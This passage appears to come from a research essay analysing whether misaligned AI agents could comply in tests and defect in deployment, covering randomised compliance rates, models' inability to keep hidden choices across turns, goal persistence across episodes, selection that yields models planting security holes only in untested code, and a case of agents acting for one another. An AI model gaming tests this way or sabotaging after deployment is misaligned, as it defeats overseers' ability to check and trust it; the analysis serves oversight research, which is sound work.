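An agent that randomises poorly can still behave differently from what the overseer predicts. In Chen and colleagues' example of disciplining, the overseer deploys any agent that complies in at least 600 of 1,000 tests, and a misaligned agent does best by complying about 61% of the time. If the agent aimed for 61% but always chose the more likely option, as Yang and Zhang's models did, it would comply every time, and the overseer's payoff would rise from 2.11 to 3. If the agent knew that it could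 only follow fixed rules, it would always defect, because it prefers not being deployed to complying in the real task. The overseer would then screen it out and get a payoff of 1.5.

Copies that follow a fixed rule also give the same answer to the same request, so the overseer learns as much from one test as from 1,000. That test shows how a deployed copy would answer the same request, but not how it would answer a slightly different one. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose at random from left, right, up, down and fire. The models favoured "up" when the words came in that order, but "left" and "right" when "up" and "down" came first. An overseer therefore has to vary the wording of her tests, not just repeat them.

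### Keeping a choice hidden

A language model can forget its own choices within a single conversation, much as the forgetful penalty taker could not stick to the result of a coin tossed before the match. Baldelli and colleagues explain that standard chat software discards a model's private reasoning after each turn. If the model hosts a game of hangman and chooses a word while reasoning, it no longer has the word when the next guess arrives. The model has perfect recall within an episode only if its reasoning stays in the context along with its replies.

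In their proof, two secret words both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The correct reply depends on the secret, but the model sees the same text in both cases and so has the same reply probabilities, which means it can't give the right answer for both words.

To test this, Baldelli and colleagues let a model play for four turns and then split the conversation into branches. In one branch, the model had to reveal its word. In each of the others, it had to say whether its word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues so far. It passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the others. In a second task, it played a patient with a hidden illness. The table gives the range of pass rates for four open models, with 50 runs of each combination.

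| What the model could keep | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and one of the four memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Private notes, rewritten at each turn in a fixed procedure | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The memory systems helped little in hangman because they store what the model and the player have said, and the model never said its secret word. Private notes solved the problem in hangman but not always in the illness task, where one model still passed only 18% of the time.

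A misaligned agent without private notes or saved reasoning would have trouble making a secret random choice at the start of a job and acting on it ten turns later. But the proof covers only choices that are not fixed in advance. An agent that always sabotaged the tenth step would have no choice to remember, just like a host that always used the same word. Developers may also give agents private notes to make them more useful, which would remove the obstacle.

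### One goal across episodes

The single-player model also requires all copies to share a goal that extends beyond their own episodes. Perrier and Bennett doubt that language-model agents are stable enough for this. They distinguish continuity (remaining the same agent during one session) from persistence (being the same agent across sessions). They question whether there was ever an agent beyond the model's random output if the same prompts and tools lead to quite different outputs. An agent whose preference for defecting came and went between episodes would have no reason to comply patiently in tests.

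Kovařík and colleagues reply that behaviour can look strategic without anyone planning it. Some weeds have come to resemble crops because farmers pull up the ones that look different. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast replication by measuring the replication rate in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast only in the other episodes.

A developer who chooses among versions of a model could produce the same effect. Suppose that, of 1,000 flawed versions, 990 write a security hole in 1% of all programs, and ten write holes only in a kind of program that the tests never include. After 1,000 tests of each version, the developer can expect to reject all of the 990 and none of the ten. The remaining ten behave as if they had been waiting for proof of deployment, though they need not have any goal.

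Selection explains why a model behaves well in tests better than it explains why the model would misbehave afterwards. The digital organisms gained from replicating fast whenever nobody was measuring their replication. A deployed model gains no such advantage from misbehaving unless something rewards it, for example if developers train later versions on user ratings that the misbehaviour raises. Without such a reward, there is little reason to expect a model to defect at the rates the formulas predict.

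The Hugging Face case offers some evidence that copies can act for a group. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. We would expect this of copies with a shared goal, but it doesn't prove that they had one, because many of the agents were looking for the same solution and each might benefit from what the others found. Some of those taking risks also believed they had already spoiled their own chances.

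### From the right answer to the right action

Even an agent with a stable goal may play badly. Yang and Zhang gave models two games in which the best strategy is random. In the first, a version of matching pennies, the model wins $1.50 if both players choose heads and $1 if both choose tails. If the choices differ, the model loses $1.50 if it chose heads and $1 if it chose tails. Its best strategy is to choose heads 40% of the time. The models could work out the strategy but didn't carry it out. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro again almost always chose the option that the best strategy favors, while three other models followed different patterns that were also incorrect.

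The second game has a similar structure but a business setting. A start-up has to choose between a luxury and an affordable product, and earns nothing if its larger rival makes the same choice. Otherwise it earns $10 million with the luxury product or $15 million with the affordable one. It can guarantee an average of $6 million by choosing luxury 60% of the time. The models were much less likely to look for this solution here and more often tried to outguess the rival. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect it to go for the $15 million, and so chose luxury. A rival who could follow that reasoning would also choose luxury and leave the start-up with nothing. The new setting changed how the models reasoned, which fits Perrier and Bennett's point about sensitivity to wording.

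Asking a model to solve the absent-minded driver's problem would reveal little about what it would do in the driver's place. It may have read that the answer is 2/3, and even if it worked this out itself, it might not act on it. A better experiment would put the model at an exit in many fresh episodes and count how often it continued.

If the model always took the more likely option, small differences in its reasoning would have large effects. A driver who plans in advance aims to continue with probability 2/3, so he would always continue and earn 1. A driver who thinks he also controls his choice at later exits, and who revises his plan until it stops changing, aims to continue with probability 4/9, so he would always exit and earn 0. If the drivers were agents under test, the first would comply in both testing and deployment, and the second would fail every test.
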